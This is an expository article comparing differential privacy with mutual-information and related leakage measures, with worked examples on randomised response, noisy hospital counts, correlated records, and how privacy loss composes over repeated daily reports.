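# Differential privacy and mutual-information leakage in systems that make decisions over time

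## What the two measures say about a system that decides step by step

Differential privacy (DP) and mutual information (MI) both measure how much a computation reveals about its input data. DP limits how much a change in one person's data can alter the probability of any output. MI measures how much, on average, someone who sees the output learns about a specified secret. Researchers have applied both to published statistics and to systems that act repeatedly, such as a program that assigns shifts or answers email.

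*Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) traces the use of MI as a privacy measure to work on genome privacy that predates DP. DP dates from a 2006 conference paper, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues later revised and extended in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau now use DP. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, finished guidelines for evaluating DP claims, partly because a software vendor may promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data.

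### The system and its observer

A sequential decision system works in steps. The state at each step is the set of facts about the user and the surroundings that bear on what to do next. The system takes an action, the state may change, and the next step begins. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose its next action based on the information it has. Some policies use only the current state, and others use the history, the record of everything up to now. The observer is whoever sees some of the outputs or actions and tries to infer the secret.

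*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) divides the state into a sensitive part u and an ordinary part x. The observer sees the actions but neither part of the state, knows the full policy, and has unlimited computing power. Hiding u from the policy is not enough to stop such an observer, because x may reveal u, as a zip code may reveal a person's race. In *adaPARL* (2023), a design for systems that adapt to their users, the policy runs on equipment near the user, while an eavesdropper in the cloud watches the actions and tries to infer information such as the user's location or mental state.

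The smallest system of this kind has one person, one secret bit x and one action, which is to report a bit y. The policy reports the true bit with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite bit otherwise, where the designer picks ε. At ε = 1, the probability of a true report is 0.731.

This is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes the usual form with coins. The respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers yes or no according to the second result. The answer is therefore true with probability 3/4, which corresponds to ε of about 1.10, and anyone who answered yes can attribute the answer to the coin. The analyst can still estimate how many people have the trait, because on average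 three quarters of those with it and one quarter of those without it will answer yes.

### Differential privacy

Let M be a random procedure that turns an input D into an output. M satisfies (ε,δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the input, so it is perfectly private but useless. The slack δ allows for rare failures, and Fioretto and colleagues advise keeping it much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure DP, or ε-DP.

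Neighbouring inputs differ only in the one unit to be protected. Two databases D and D′ are commonly defined as neighbours either when one person's record is present in D and absent from D′, or when both have the same size and one record has different contents. The input can also be a single value from one person, in which case x = 0 and x = 1 are neighbours. DP applied this way, to each person's data before the system receives them, is called local DP.

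Under randomised response, a report of 1 has probability 0.731 if the bit is 1 and 0.269 if it is 0, a ratio of e, or about 2.718. The same ratio holds for a report of 0, with the roles exchanged. So the system satisfies DP with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and 1 is the smallest ε possible when δ = 0.

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the observer's odds cannot shift by more than ε, as Cuff and Yu (2016) put it in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*. Someone who started at even odds and sees a report of 1 now puts the chance that the bit is 1 at 73%. Someone who started at one in a hundred goes to 2.7%. In both cases the report multiplied the odds by e. The only probabilities in the definition are those of the system's own coin flips, which is why Dwork and colleagues can say that it makes sense whatever else the observer knows or later finds out.

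### Entropy and mutual information

Unlike DP, MI requires a prior, the probability distribution of the secret before anybody observes anything. The entropy of the prior, H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)), summed over all values of the secret, measures how much there is to learn. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, or about 0.693 nats. A secret that the observer already knows has an entropy of zero.

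After seeing the output Y, the observer has some uncertainty left. Its average over all outputs is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), and mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is zero exactly when the output and the secret are independent, and it can never exceed H(X).

Suppose the secret bit is a fair coin and ε = 1. Whichever report arrives, the observer assigns probability 0.731 to one value and 0.269 to the other. The remaining entropy is 0.731 · ln(1/0.731) + 0.269 · ln(1/0.269) = 0.582 nats. The leak is therefore 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 nats, or 0.160 bits, which is about a sixth of the bit's initial entropy. The leaks for other values of ε are as follows.

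| ε | Chance of a true report | MI in nats (fair coin) | MI in bits (fair coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.502 | 0.725 |

The two scales are plainly not proportional. Cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 cuts the leak roughly ninety times.

If ε stays at 1 but the bit records a rare condition that one person in a hundred has, the leak drops to 0.0046 nats, mostly because the bit's entropy was only 0.056 nats to begin with. The system and its DP guarantee are unchanged. The leak is also an average over possible reports. A report of 1 raises the observer's uncertainty to 0.123 nats, because a near-certain no becomes slightly less certain. The far more common reports of 0 lower it, which brings the average below the original 0.056 nats.

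Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the average amount that Y reveals about X to an observer who already knows Z. It can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). Cuff and Yu give an extreme example in which it is smaller. Everyone in a database has the same bit, set by a fair coin flip, and a curator publishes the average with enough noise for differential privacy. If the database is large, the noise is tiny, so an outsider learns nearly one bit about each person. An observer who already knows everyone else's entry learns nothing about the remaining person.

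### Processing the output afterwards

Neither guarantee weakens when someone processes the output further without using the secret again. For DP, this property is called post-processing. Suppose we apply a fixed function g to the output. The result lands in a set S exactly when the original output lands in the set of values that g maps into S. The DP inequality holds for every set of original outputs, so it also holds for g's result. A random g is a mixture of fixed functions, so the bound holds in that case too.

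The data-processing inequality is the matching fact for MI. If Z depends on the secret X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Cundy and Ermon rely on this when they treat MI as an upper bound on leakage to every observer, including those with less data or computing power than the ideal one.

Both numbers can also go down. Suppose a middleman receives the report at ε = 1 and flips it with probability 0.269 before passing it on. The final report is true with probability 0.607, so it satisfies DP with ε of about 0.43, and for a fair coin it leaks 0.023 nats.

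If the policy sees only the noisy report, the report's privacy protection extends to every later action, however many there are. Once an action uses the bit itself, that protection no longer carries over, and the action needs its own analysis.

### Four choices on which the measures differ

Theorems connect the two measures for a single release, but one difference is that DP bounds the worst case while MI bounds an average. Take a system that reveals the bit outright with probability 0.16 and otherwise sends a blank. For a fair coin it leaks 0.16 bits, the same as randomised response at ε = 1, but its DP guarantee is much weaker. The output "the bit is 1" has probability 0.16 when that is true and zero when it is false, so δ must be at least 0.16 for any finite ε. Dwork and colleagues discuss a database version, which publishes each record with some small probability, and reject it because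 it sacrifices the privacy of a few people on every run. Exposing a few people completely can give the same average as leaking a little about everyone, which is a good reason not to offer an individual an MI figure as a personal promise.

MI also depends on the prior, and a figure computed with the wrong one describes a different population. One remedy is to take the largest value over all priors, as Cuff and Yu do. For randomised response, a fair-coin prior already gives the largest value, so the figure at ε = 1 stays at 0.111 nats. DP needs no prior, but Cundy and Ermon point out that it compares neighbouring courses of events regardless of how likely they are, while a policy that acts on the world can make some of them rare.

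The measures also differ in what they protect. DP protects a unit of input, which may be a person, one day's record, or everything that one person contributes over time, while MI protects whatever secret the analyst names. Dwork and colleagues use the example of Alice, whom the observer knows to be a smoker. The observer learns from a study that smoking is associated with lung disease and concludes that Alice is at risk. This is not a breach under DP, since the study would have had the same result without her. It may well count as leakage under MI between Alice's health and the published result, because the observer learned something about her. Which measure is flawed here depends on whether the aim is to make it safe for Alice to take part or to keep her health unknown.

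Finally, both measures require specifying which outputs the observer sees. For MI, Cundy and Ermon describe four cases. The observer may see one action and try to infer the sensitive state at that moment, see all the actions and try to infer that same state, or see all the actions and try to infer the sensitive state at every moment. In the fourth case, the observer also sees the ordinary states. MI never decreases from one case to the next. For DP, a system that gives each person a personal recommendation can hardly hide that person's data from them, so joint DP covers only what everyone else receives.

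### Why the order of events matters

A system that makes one report incurs a privacy loss only once. With many reports, the losses add up. An observer who receives a fresh noisy report of the same bit every day can estimate the bit by taking the majority. Judging each step alone can also miss leakage. Cuff and Yu describe a system that first releases a secret scrambled with a random key and later releases the key. Each release on its own is independent of the secret, but the two together reveal it completely. The leakage from the second release therefore has to be measured given what the observer already has.

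A secret can also change over time. A person's locations at noon and at midnight are different but related secrets, and a system that hides today's value may disclose yesterday's. The same issue arises in DP in the choice of the unit of protection, which can be one record at one time (event-level) or a person's whole contribution (user-level).

The hardest complication is that actions affect later states, including the sensitive ones. In an example from Cundy and Ermon, a program assigns shifts at a workplace and should not reveal who has a medical condition. It could spend money early on assistive equipment so that everybody can work any shift and later assignments no longer depend on health. An MI constraint accounts for this effect because MI averages over a distribution that the policy shapes. It is less clear what to compare for DP. Changing one early input changes the actions and the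 states that follow, so two histories that began as neighbours may have little in common by the end. In 2020 Cundy and Ermon knew of no agreed definition of DP for this general setting.

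## One noisy answer: what each guarantee implies about the other

A hospital holds a one-bit record for each of 1,000 patients, 1 if the patient has a certain condition and 0 if not. An analyst asks how many patients have the condition. The hospital adds random noise to the true count and publishes the result once.

The usual choice is Laplace noise, which has density e^(−|r|/b)/(2b) at r, where the hospital picks the scale b. Changing one patient's bit shifts the true count, and therefore the Laplace curve, by one. This changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so the published count satisfies ε-DP with ε = 1/b. A scale of 10 gives ε = 0.1 and an average error of 10 patients.

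How much this answer leaks about one patient depends on what the observer already knows about the other 999. Theorems on DP and MI that seem to contradict each other often assume different observers.

### From differential privacy to mutual information

Cuff and Yu work with an observer who knows every record except one. They define mutual-information differential privacy (MI-DP), which a mechanism (the random procedure that produces the answer) satisfies at level μ if

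I(X_i; Y | X_−i) ≤ μ nats

for every person i and every prior over databases. Here X_i is the person's record, X_−i is everyone else's and Y is the published answer. The definition does not mention neighbouring databases, since fixing all the other records has the same effect. Their main theorem places MI-DP between the two usual forms of DP: it is weaker than ε-DP and at least as strong as (ε,δ)-DP.

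The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the average of ln(P/Q) when outcomes follow P. Let P and Q be the distributions of the answer for two neighbouring databases. Under ε-DP the logarithm never exceeds ε, so neither does its average. The average is in fact smaller than ε, because the negative logarithms cancel part of the positive ones. There must be some negative ones, since P and Q both sum to one and P therefore cannot be larger than Q everywhere. Cuff and Yu give the simple bound min(ε, ε²) and the tightest possible bound, which simplifies to ε·tanh(ε/2). The second bound is 0.462 nats at ε = 1 and close to ε²/2 when ε is small.

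The conditional mutual information (MI) is the average KL divergence between two distributions of the answer, one given the whole database and the other given every record except one person's. The second distribution is a mixture over the possible values of the missing record, and each value gives a neighbouring database. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from its parts. The bound on the divergence between neighbours therefore also bounds the conditional MI.

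This step is loose. Randomised response at ε = 1 has a divergence of 0.462 nats between its two cases but leaks at most 0.111 nats. The mixture includes the true case, so it is closer to that case than the opposite case is. For the hospital's count at ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.0050 nats, while an observer who knows the other 999 records and starts from even odds gains about 0.0012 nats.

### From mutual information back to differential privacy

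Suppose a mechanism satisfies MI-DP at level μ. Take any two neighbouring databases and a prior that puts all its weight on them. Every record but one is then certain, so conditional MI and ordinary MI coincide. By the data-processing inequality, for any set S of outputs, knowing only whether the answer fell in S gives at most μ nats of information about which database is the real one. Cuff and Yu show that the probability of the answer falling in S therefore differs by at most √(2μ) between the two databases. This holds for every S and every pair of neighbours, so the mechanism satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = √(2μ).

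Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small δ from an MI bound requires a much smaller leak. A leak of 0.001 nats gives only δ = 0.045, and reaching δ = 10⁻⁶ would take a leak below 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats. Allowing a positive ε permits a smaller δ, but δ stays above a positive threshold that depends on μ, so an MI bound alone never yields pure DP.

Cuff and Yu call MI-DP and (ε,δ)-DP equivalent if either the answer or each record has a limited number of possible values. "Equivalent" means that driving the parameters of one guarantee to zero drives those of the other to zero, though their values may differ. Under this condition, DP with ε = 0 and slack δ implies MI-DP at level 2h(δ) + 2δ·ln M, where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. M is the number of possible answers or the number of possible record values plus one, whichever is smaller. The limit on possible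 values matters because a mechanism that reveals a record with probability δ leaks δ·ln N nats when the record has N equally likely values, and this grows without bound as N does.

The two definitions also treat groups differently. If two databases differ in k records, an ε-DP mechanism still satisfies the DP inequality between them with kε in place of ε. MI-DP has no such rule. Suppose two people each hold a 64-bit number. If the numbers match, the mechanism publishes the number with probability 0.001, and if they differ, it publishes the word "different" with probability 0.001. Otherwise it publishes a blank. Someone who knows one number can learn only whether the other matches it, which is at most 0.0007 nats of information. But the mechanism can leak 0.044 nats about the pair together, and this leak grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Cuff and Yu suggest that the lack of a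 group rule may be an advantage, since ε-DP limits the information an answer can give about a whole database of n people to nε nats, which makes the answer less useful when the database is small.

### Small leaks that break differential privacy

Suppose a mechanism publishes a patient's bit with probability 0.001 and otherwise sends a blank. It leaks at most 0.0007 nats, whatever the prior. Neither this mechanism nor the system that revealed a bit with probability 0.16 satisfies ε-DP for any finite ε. But this mechanism does satisfy DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, as the theorem requires.

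Mutual information can be small even when a patient's status is fully disclosed, if the condition is rare. If one person in 10,000 has the condition and the hospital announces each patient's status, the entropy of the bit is 0.0001·ln(10,000) + 0.9999·ln(1/0.9999), or about 0.00102 nats, and the announcement leaks all of it. That is less than a hundredth of what randomised response leaks about a fair coin at ε = 1. Yet for a patient who has the condition, the observer's probability rises from one in 10,000 to certainty. Mutual information is an average over patients, and such patients are too rare to affect it much.

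Maximising over priors fixes this second problem, because the same announcement leaks 0.693 nats about a fair coin and so fails any strict MI-DP limit. It doesn't fix the case where the mechanism publishes the bit one time in a thousand, because there the average is over the mechanism's own randomness.

*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) also uses a rare secret to show that low MI does not imply DP, and it adds a case in which DP looks too strict. In the limiting form of that case, there are 1,000 possible secrets and the mechanism names one of the 999 wrong ones at random. The observer can rule out one candidate and learns 0.001 nats. No finite ε covers this mechanism, because each output has zero probability under the secret it names and positive probability under every other secret. Alvim and colleagues call the near-exclusion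 of a single candidate harmless, which seems reasonable when 999 remain.

### A differentially private answer that gives everything away

The opposite failure can occur only when records depend on one another, as in the database of identical bits that Cuff and Yu describe. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients share a water supply, and either all or none of them carry an infection, with even odds. The true count is then 0 or 1,000. The noise has a scale of 10, so although the mechanism is still 0.1-DP, an observer who guesses whichever total is nearer to the published figure errs with probability ½·e^(−50), about one in 10²².

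The leak about a single patient's bit, in nats, now depends entirely on the setting.

| Prior on the 1,000 bits | Observer knows no records | Observer knows the other 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Copies of one fair coin | 0.693 | 0 |

DP and MI-DP limit only the values in the right-hand column. That is enough when records are independent, because Cuff and Yu prove that an observer who knows less then also learns less. Copies are different because the two possible databases differ in 1,000 records, so the group rule allows the ratio between their output probabilities to be as large as e^100. Correlation between one person's records over time can have the same effect.

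du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, turn this into a general theorem. For every ε, however small, and every number of bits, there is a database size, a prior and an ε-DP mechanism that leaks at least that many bits on average. Their mechanism is again a count with Laplace noise. Under their prior, the true count is always a multiple of some number k, and all the multiples from 0 to n are equally likely. The observer rounds the published figure to the nearest multiple, which is right with probability about 1 − e^(−kε/2). The leak is then at least

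(1 − e^(−kε/2)) · log₂(1 + n/k) − 1 bits.

With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and a million people, this comes to 12.2 bits. If the observer also knows an ordering that puts everyone with the condition before everyone without it, the count reveals every record.

Alvim and colleagues seem to have proved the reverse two years earlier. They state that DP does bound the MI between the true answer and the published one, with no conditioning on other records, and that the bound goes to zero with ε. The formula they print for it contains an error. For small ε it turns negative whenever the published answer has more than half a nat of entropy, and mutual information is never negative. Under their assumptions the conclusion holds anyway, since the argument from divergence to MI gives a valid bound of 2ε·tanh(ε). (The 2 appears because they define neighbours by adding or removing a record, so changing a record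 takes two steps.)

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The proof compares every possible input with a single reference input, using a lemma about databases that differ in one record. This is valid when any two possible inputs are neighbours, as they are if the database has one record or the observer knows all the others. In a count over 1,000 patients, however, the inputs that give the lowest and highest counts differ in all 1,000 records. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz let the database grow and choose a prior that keeps the possible counts far apart.

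A count of a million independent fair coins, with the same noise, still leaks about 5.2 bits about the database as a whole, so correlation does not explain all of the leakage. This information is about the total, which the count is meant to reveal, and hardly any of it concerns a particular person. Correlation increases the leakage and lets an observer infer a fact about an individual from the total.

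As a remedy, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz propose information privacy, under which no output may change the probability of any possible database by more than a factor of e^ε. This implies 2ε-DP and caps the average leak at ε nats, whatever the number of people. But an answer that carries at most 0.1 nats about a million people is of little use. They concede that DP has the practical advantage of needing no prior. PAC privacy, a later guarantee that also rests on MI, needs a stated distribution of the data to bound an attacker's success.

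### Measures that lie between the two

Mutual information can rank two leaks in the wrong order when the concern is that an attacker will guess the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, which compares two systems that leak a random 64-bit key. The first reveals the whole key one time in eight, and the second always reveals the first nine bits. The mutual information is 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, but an attacker with one guess succeeds at least an eighth of the time against the first and about three times in 10¹⁷ against the second.

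Min-entropy leakage measures this kind of attack. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try:

ln [ Σ_y max_x p(x)·p(y|x) / max_x p(x) ].

For randomised response at ε = 1, if the true answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the report raises the chance of guessing it correctly from 0.5 to 0.731, a leakage of 0.380 nats. The measure still depends on the prior. If one person in a hundred has the condition, the best guess is "no" whichever answer is reported, so the leakage is zero.

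DP bounds min-entropy leakage, but for a whole database the bound must grow with the number of people. *Differential Privacy: on the trade-off between Utility and Information Leakage* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) proves that with u people and v possible values per person, the leakage is at most u·ln(v·e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε)) nats, and gives mechanisms that reach this limit. For 1,000 patients with one bit each and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48.8 nats out of a possible 693. If the observer already knows all the other patients' records, the limit for the remaining patient is ε, or 0.1 nats. Low min-entropy leakage does not bound ε in return, because an output that almost never occurs can violate DP while hardly affecting the average.

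Maximal leakage extends the guessing test to observers with unknown aims. Issa and colleagues let the observer try to guess any function of the secret, including one that involves further randomness, and take the largest factor by which the output can improve the guess. For discrete data the logarithm of that factor has a short formula:

L(X→Y) = ln Σ_y max_x p(y|x),

where the maximum covers all values of x that have positive probability. The prior matters only through which values are possible. Maximal leakage is never less than MI, and no fixed multiple of MI bounds it from above. Local DP does bound it: if any two values of the secret count as neighbours, maximal leakage is at most ε.

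The measures differ most clearly on the cases already described. In the table below, leakage is in nats, and the fourth column from the right gives the smallest ε for which pure DP holds.

| System and secret | Pure DP | MI | Min-entropy leakage | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, fair coin | ε = 1 | 0.111 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Fair coin, published one time in 1,000 | none | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
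| Random 64-bit key, published one time in 1,000 | none | 0.044 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Condition of 1 in 10,000, announced outright | none | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.693 |
| Bit copied into 1,000 records, noisy count | ε = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Maximal leakage flags the announced condition and the published key, both of which look minor when measured by MI. It deliberately does not flag the coin published one time in 1,000, because Issa and colleagues assume a designer who tolerates a revealing event if it is rare enough. It also limits the damage from correlation. For the noisy count of 1,000 patients, maximal leakage is about 3.9 nats if every count is possible, so no observer can multiply the average chance of guessing any fact about the database by more than about 50, whatever the correlations.

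Rényi DP fills the gap differently, by comparing neighbouring databases as DP does but averaging over outputs. Mironov introduced it in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017). For an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average when outcomes follow Q. A mechanism satisfies (α,ε)-Rényi DP if this is at most ε for all neighbours. A higher order gives more weight to the outputs that best distinguish the two databases. As *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes, the definition extends to α = 1, where it becomes KL divergence, and to infinite α, where it is exactly ε-DP. For randomised response at ε = 1, the divergence is 0.462 at order 1, 0.735 at order 2, 0.965 at order 10 and 1 in the limit.

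A Rényi bound suits Gaussian noise, for which no finite ε works with δ = 0 because the ratio of two shifted bell curves has no upper limit. If the hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, the Rényi bound at order α is ε(α) = α/200. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) gives a standard conversion, in which ε is the smallest value of ε(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) over all orders α above 1. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the count satisfies DP with ε of about 0.53.

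Rényi DP is stricter than MI about rare but severe leaks. Publishing the coin one time in 1,000 gives infinite divergence at every order from 1 upwards, because one value of the bit can produce an output that the other cannot. But Rényi DP has the same limitation as DP on correlated records, so the copied bits still count as safe under it.

### Inference from other people's data

Whether the copied bits count against DP depends on what one thinks a privacy guarantee should protect people from. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet this standard. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) recounts that she acknowledged in her 2006 paper that a bad disclosure can still happen under DP. DP assures a person that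 the presence of her own data will not cause the disclosure, and that she could not have prevented it by withholding her data.

Defenders of DP regard this as the right place to draw the line. An early version of the argument uses the example of a person who retreats to a mountaintop cave. An analyst can still learn about that person from everyone else's records, so that information was never the person's to withhold. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues in causal terms that a study cannot have breached the privacy of someone born after its data were collected, even if its findings allow an accurate inference about them. MI compares beliefs before and after a release, and by that standard any study that links smoking to disease would breach smokers' privacy.

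The argument mattered in practice in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to release data under DP. Kenny and colleagues had used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the DP version of the data as with the 2010 figures, and the researchers concluded that DP might not protect privacy universally. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the result showed DP working as intended. They wrote that calling it a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack", because the predictor captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population, and its prediction for a person changes if that person moves house.

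Critics answer that the person is still harmed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Inferential or Differential*, give the example of Alice, one of 100 women in a postcode whose records are in a hospital database. If 99 of the 100 have HIV, anyone who knows Alice's sex and postcode can infer that she very probably has it, and removing her record would hardly change that. Wang and colleagues reject the cave argument because Alice gave her data to an organisation she trusted to protect her, and it fully controls what it publishes. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, also object to the assumption that learning about one record from others is never a violation.

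Wang and colleagues also show that noise may not prevent the inference. An attacker asks for the number of women in the postcode and the number of them with HIV, each with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, and divides one answer by the other. With 100 women, the expected ratio is only 2% too high, but the paper's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.2, which leaves the attacker with considerable doubt. With 1,000 women, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, and the attacker has a reliable estimate.

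Wang and colleagues are less persuasive on Dwork's impossibility proof. In Dwork's example, an attacker knows that a woman is two inches shorter than average, and learns her height once a database gives the average. Wang and colleagues reply that a deviation can itself be sensitive, as when someone has had ten times the average number of HIV tests. That is true, but it shows only that some background facts are already private. They do not explain how to publish an average without letting an attacker combine it with a harmless background fact to learn something private.

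Both sides have a point, and the group rule helps show when each applies. No single woman in Alice's postcode could have prevented the inference, but all 100 together could have by staying out of the database. At ε = 0.1 per person, a group of 100 has a combined parameter of 10, which permits a ratio of about 22,000 and gives the group very little protection. The hospital could protect the group as a unit at ε = 0.1 by raising the noise scale to 1,000. That much noise would make a count within one postcode useless but would barely change a count in a study of a million smokers.

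## A report sent every day: how loss adds up over time

A health app asks its user one yes-or-no question every evening for 30 days and reports the answer to a research server using randomised response at ε = 1. Each report uses fresh randomness and is true with probability 0.731. The observer sees every report. If the question is "Do you have diabetes?", the true answer is the same every evening, but if it is "Did you drink alcohol today?", the answer can change. For simplicity, suppose that the diabetes answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and that the alcohol answer is a new fair coin flip each day.

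### The same bit for a month, or a new one each day

When the bit never changes, the observer can guess it by taking a majority vote over the reports and breaking ties with a coin flip. The table shows how quickly this guess becomes accurate, with MI in nats.

| Reports | User-level ε | Majority vote wrong (same bit) | MI, same bit | MI, new bit each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
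| 7 | 7 | 8.9% | 0.462 | 0.777 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.39% | 0.683 | 3.33 |

After a month the observer has learned almost the whole bit. Mutual information cannot exceed the bit's entropy of 0.693 nats, however long the study runs, but ε keeps growing with each report. User-level differential privacy compares any two versions of the person's whole month. Thirty reports of "yes" are e^30 (about 10¹³) times more likely if the true answer is always yes than if it is always no, so the user-level ε is 30.

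With a new bit each day, the observer's chance of being right about any one evening stays at 73.1%. The event-level ε, which limits what a report can reveal about one evening's answer, stays at 1. Total MI still grows by 0.111 nats a day, because the secret is now the whole month of evenings. After 30 days it reaches 3.33 nats, out of the 20.8 nats of entropy in 30 coin flips.

In one case ε grows while MI levels off, and in the other MI grows while ε stays constant. ε limits how far the reports can move any observer's odds. This includes an observer who started with odds of a trillion to one against the true answer, for whom the thirtieth report still matters. MI measures the average uncertainty removed for an observer who started at even odds. That observer was nearly certain by the third week, so later reports have little uncertainty left to remove.

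The app and its DP guarantees are the same in both cases, with an event-level ε of 1 and a user-level ε of 30. Only the prior differs, and DP does not use one, so someone has to choose the unit that suits the data. For the diabetes question, the event-level guarantee compares a month of yeses with an impossible history, a month that contains a single no. The event-level ε of 1 is correct, but it gives little assurance of privacy.

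Leakage rate, the total MI divided by the number of steps, can mislead in the other direction. After 30 days it is 0.023 nats a day for the diabetes question and 0.111 for the drinking question, and the diabetes rate tends to zero as the study goes on. Ranking by rate makes the diabetes app look safer, even though its reports reveal the secret completely.

### Adding up the losses

The 30 comes from basic composition, the rule that the ε values of separate releases add. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves it in a few lines. If each release uses independent noise, the probability of a whole sequence of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Moving to a neighbouring input multiplies each probability by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product by at most e raised to the sum of the ε values. The δ values add too.

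In Steinke's example of why this matters, an employer receives running totals of how many staff are in treatment for cancer. Each total is harmless alone, but if the total goes up on the day a new person joins, the employer can guess that the new person is in treatment. Adding noise to every total also makes the difference between two totals noisy.

MI adds up by the chain rule:

I(X; Y₁,…,Yₙ) = Σ I(X; Y_t | Y₁,…,Y_{t−1}).

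Each term measures how much the new report reveals to someone who has kept all the earlier ones. For the diabetes question, the first report contributes 0.111 nats, the second 0.088 and the thirtieth 0.0014. For the drinking question, every report contributes 0.111 nats, because earlier evenings don't help predict today's.

The chain rule is an equality, while basic composition is only an upper bound. But using the chain rule requires the joint distribution of the secret and all the outputs. Two hospitals that hold records on the same patient and never speak to each other can add their ε values and get a valid guarantee. They cannot add their MI figures, as Cuff and Yu's example of the scrambled secret and its key shows. (PAC privacy has its own way of combining MI bounds.)

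The bound from basic composition is also pessimistic. Privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under two neighbouring inputs. For the unchanging bit, the loss averages 13.9 and reaches the bound of 30 only if all 30 reports are true, which happens about once in 12,000 runs. Steinke finds the same pattern with Laplace noise. When k counts all change by one, the loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise draws fall on the same side, which has probability 2^(−k).

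The gap also shows in how often an observer must guess wrong. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) treats DP as a limit on how small the two error probabilities can be when deciding between neighbouring databases. If the two errors are equally likely and δ = 0, each has a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this minimum is 26.9%, exactly the error rate of a single report. At ε = 30 it is about 10⁻¹³, but the majority vote is wrong 0.39% of the time.

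Advanced composition gets a smaller ε by letting a small δ absorb the rare bad sequences. For k releases that each satisfy ε-DP, Kairouz and colleagues quote the standard form, in which the whole satisfies DP with slack δ and

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k·ln(1/δ)).

For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, basic composition gives a total ε of 100, and this formula gives 25.7. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) state a tighter version whose first term is kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), giving a total of 20.2. Kairouz and colleagues also derive the exact optimum, which is about 18 here.

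The first term of the tighter formula bounds the average loss, and the second allows for random variation around that average. Because (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) equals tanh(ε/2), the first term is k times ε·tanh(ε/2), the bound on average loss that Cuff and Yu used to derive an MI bound from DP. In the example, the first term is 5.0 and the second is 15.2, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. The first term grows in proportion to k, while the second grows only in proportion to √k.

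The saving depends on there being many small losses. For the health app's 30 reports at ε = 1 each, with the same δ, the tighter formula gives 40, which is worse than the plain sum of 30.

### Releases that depend on earlier ones

Composition still applies if a researcher changes the next week's question after seeing the first week's reports. In the experiment that Kairouz and colleagues analyse, an adversary uses all the earlier answers to pick two neighbouring databases, a query and a mechanism at each step. One hidden bit decides whether the first or the second database of each pair supplies the answers, and the adversary tries to guess it. The guarantees hold because each mechanism draws fresh randomness and meets its DP bound whatever the earlier outputs were, so multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same total as before.

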